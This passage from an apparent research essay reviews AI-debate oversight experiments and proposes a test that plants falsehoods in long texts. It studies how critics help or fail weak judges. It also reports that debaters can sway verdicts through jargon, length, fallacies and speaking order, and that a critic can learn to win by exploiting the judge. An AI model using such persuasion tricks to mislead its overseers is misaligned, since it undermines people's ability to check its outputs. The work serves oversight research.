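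Selecting better critiques made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the argument that a critic protects the judge by improving along with the persuader, but the test used only 28 problems, so noise could have hidden a modest benefit. The search was also weak. Choosing the best of 20 is only about 2 nats by the measure Gao and colleagues used, so a single ordinary critique may have been enough to counter it.

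Cost limits the scale of such experiments. Each problem needed 52,500 model responses and cost about $500, even though the critic had only 50 attempts per solution.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps in some settings and not in others. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and grid puzzles. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, so the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution.

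Debate helped in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's view without testing it. One judge checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts it gave without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it gave with one. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

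They also found that the first critique produced the whole benefit and rebuttals added nothing. A commenter on their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that a critic who is free to agree is part of a more elaborate grading system, not an adversary. The researchers accepted that their version wasn't adversarial, so their results are better evidence about honest assistance than about two sides trying to win.

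Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped human raters find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. They also cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight. Debate did best, but all four became less reliable as the capability gap between the overseen system and its overseer grew.

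### Human judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not meaningfully change with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%).

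The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below chance. Its final accuracy corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Carro's study is stronger evidence that debate can get judges to abandon a mistaken belief than that it makes them reliably accurate.

Combining votes helped human judges more. When groups voted after reading a debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports Irving and colleagues' suggestion of using several judges. Discussion did not improve human judges' accuracy further. Among copies of one AI model, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority often gave up correct answers. Discussion raised the accuracy of a panel of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to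 64.3%.

Reading debates had mixed effects on single AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Overseers therefore can't assume that an AI judge trained to imitate people will respond to a debate as people do.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested manipulation more directly. Each of 369 people read an AI debate about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a dubious technique:

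- It built its case around information that the judge had met early on.
- It committed logical fallacies.
- It used impressive jargon.
- It wrote at greater length.

These techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Starting from even odds, this shifts the log-odds by about 0.35 nats. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

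The experiment may overstate the danger of manipulation in a real debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. Only 30% of judges could identify the manipulative side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. An opponent who pointed out the manipulation might therefore reduce its effect. But Liu and colleagues gave the debaters fixed techniques, and a trained debater might find more effective ones.

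### The safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. UK AISI sketched one for an AI system trained by debate, with Marie Buhl as lead author. It mainly addresses low-stakes alignment, where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster, so good behaviour on average is enough.

According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument depends on four conditions:

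- Debate gives a reward signal that people can trust.
- Training converges, so that the system actually learns to play the debate game well.
- The system explores enough during training to find the better strategies.
- Obfuscated arguments don't defeat the judge.

Kenton's results offer some support for the first condition in maths, at least while word limits constrain the critic. They also show why convergence isn't enough by itself, since a critic can become very good at winning by exploiting the judge. According to the sketch, it is still unclear whether debate will work when the debaters have limited computing power, as all real debaters do.

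Choosing background text is not a low-stakes problem in this sense, because people rely on a single text for every target question.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas older safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. For background text, following those industries would mean checking how a text performs both before people adopt it and while they use it.

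### How scoring background text differs

Almost all of these experiments ask a short question with a known answer. A judge scoring z must instead estimate how likely it is that all the claims in a long text are true, with no known answer to check the estimate against. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* is an exception because its questions have no correct answers, so it couldn't measure judges' accuracy.

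Debate worked best when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge hadn't read. The judge won't have read most of z either, but in the reading experiments the passage determined the right answer. A quotation from z can show what z claims, or that two of its claims conflict, but it can't show that a claim is true of the world. The reading experiments are therefore better evidence that debate can find contradictions in z than that it can find a falsehood consistent with the rest of z.

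The experiments without an information gap are more relevant to false claims. In those experiments, the judge could run through a program or check a step of arithmetic, and the critic mainly showed the judge where to look. A critic should help in the same way with the false sentence about interest rates, because a reader can follow the factory example. For the vaccine claim, which affects only target questions, the judge has nothing to check. Elasky's results suggest that a critic does little to help a judge who can't or won't test the critic's claims.

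The judges' weaknesses probably carry over to long texts more readily than their successes. A long text would not make people less sensitive to length, jargon or speaking order, and they would have less time for each claim. None of the experiments tested whether judges can combine many local judgments into one probability, which was Irving's main doubt about scoring z.

### A test with planted falsehoods

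Experimenters could measure how well debate scores a long text by planting falsehoods in otherwise accurate texts. They might prepare 100 texts of about 40 pages each, on subjects where they have good records and the judges know little. They would make five altered copies of each.

| Planted change | What it would test |
| --- | --- |
| One false claim that conflicts with common knowledge | Whether a critic can draw attention to an error that the judge can check |
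| One false claim that matters only for later years | Whether a critic can lower the score when the known data are silent |
| Two claims, 30 pages apart, that can't both be true | Whether debate finds contradictions between distant passages |
| Three claims that conflict only when taken together | Whether it finds contradictions that checking pairs would miss |
| Forty estimates that are each slightly too confident | Whether it notices an error spread across the text |

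Each judge would have half an hour with one text. Some would work alone, and others would have an AI adviser that defends the text, a critic that attacks it, or both. Half the texts should be unaltered, so that a judge can't do well by always objecting. The unaltered texts should include surprising but true claims, to show how often critics persuade judges to reject them.

At the end, judges would estimate how many out of 100 texts like this one are entirely true. Tversky and Kahneman's health survey suggests that asking for a count reduces the conjunction fallacy. The natural logarithm of the judge's answer divided by 100 gives a rough plausibility score. The experimenters could then compare how many nats each planted change lowers the score by, with and without a critic.

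Suppose 30% of unaided judges and 45% of judges assisted by a critic reject an altered text. Detecting that difference takes about 160 judges for each combination of change and assistance. With as many unaltered texts as altered ones, the whole experiment needs 6,400 readings, or 3,200 hours of judging. That is a lot of time, but Khan's human judges spent over 1,000 hours on debates.

In a smaller experiment, researchers could tell some critics exactly where the falsehood is, others only that there is one, and the rest nothing. If only the fully informed critics succeed, the hard part is finding the falsehood. If even they fail, the judges either can't follow the explanation or don't believe it, as in Kenton's experiment with critics who were supposed to convince the judge of the truth.

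To test whether debate withstands a stronger persuader, the experimenters would have an AI system write 1,000 versions of each planted passage. A learned judge trained on unaided readers would select the most plausible of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 versions, and judges would then read the selected texts with and without a critic. If the critic keeps judges accurate, the penalty for the falsehood should hold steady in the debates as the number of versions grows, even as it shrinks for unaided readers. The experimenters should also vary how hard the critic searches for arguments, since Arcadia Alignment's results leave open whether that matters.

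Even if critics exposed all 300 planted falsehoods in an experiment, the experimenters could be 95% confident only that critics miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. A search of a million candidate texts could still find one that such reliable critics miss, as in the earlier example of rare manipulative texts.
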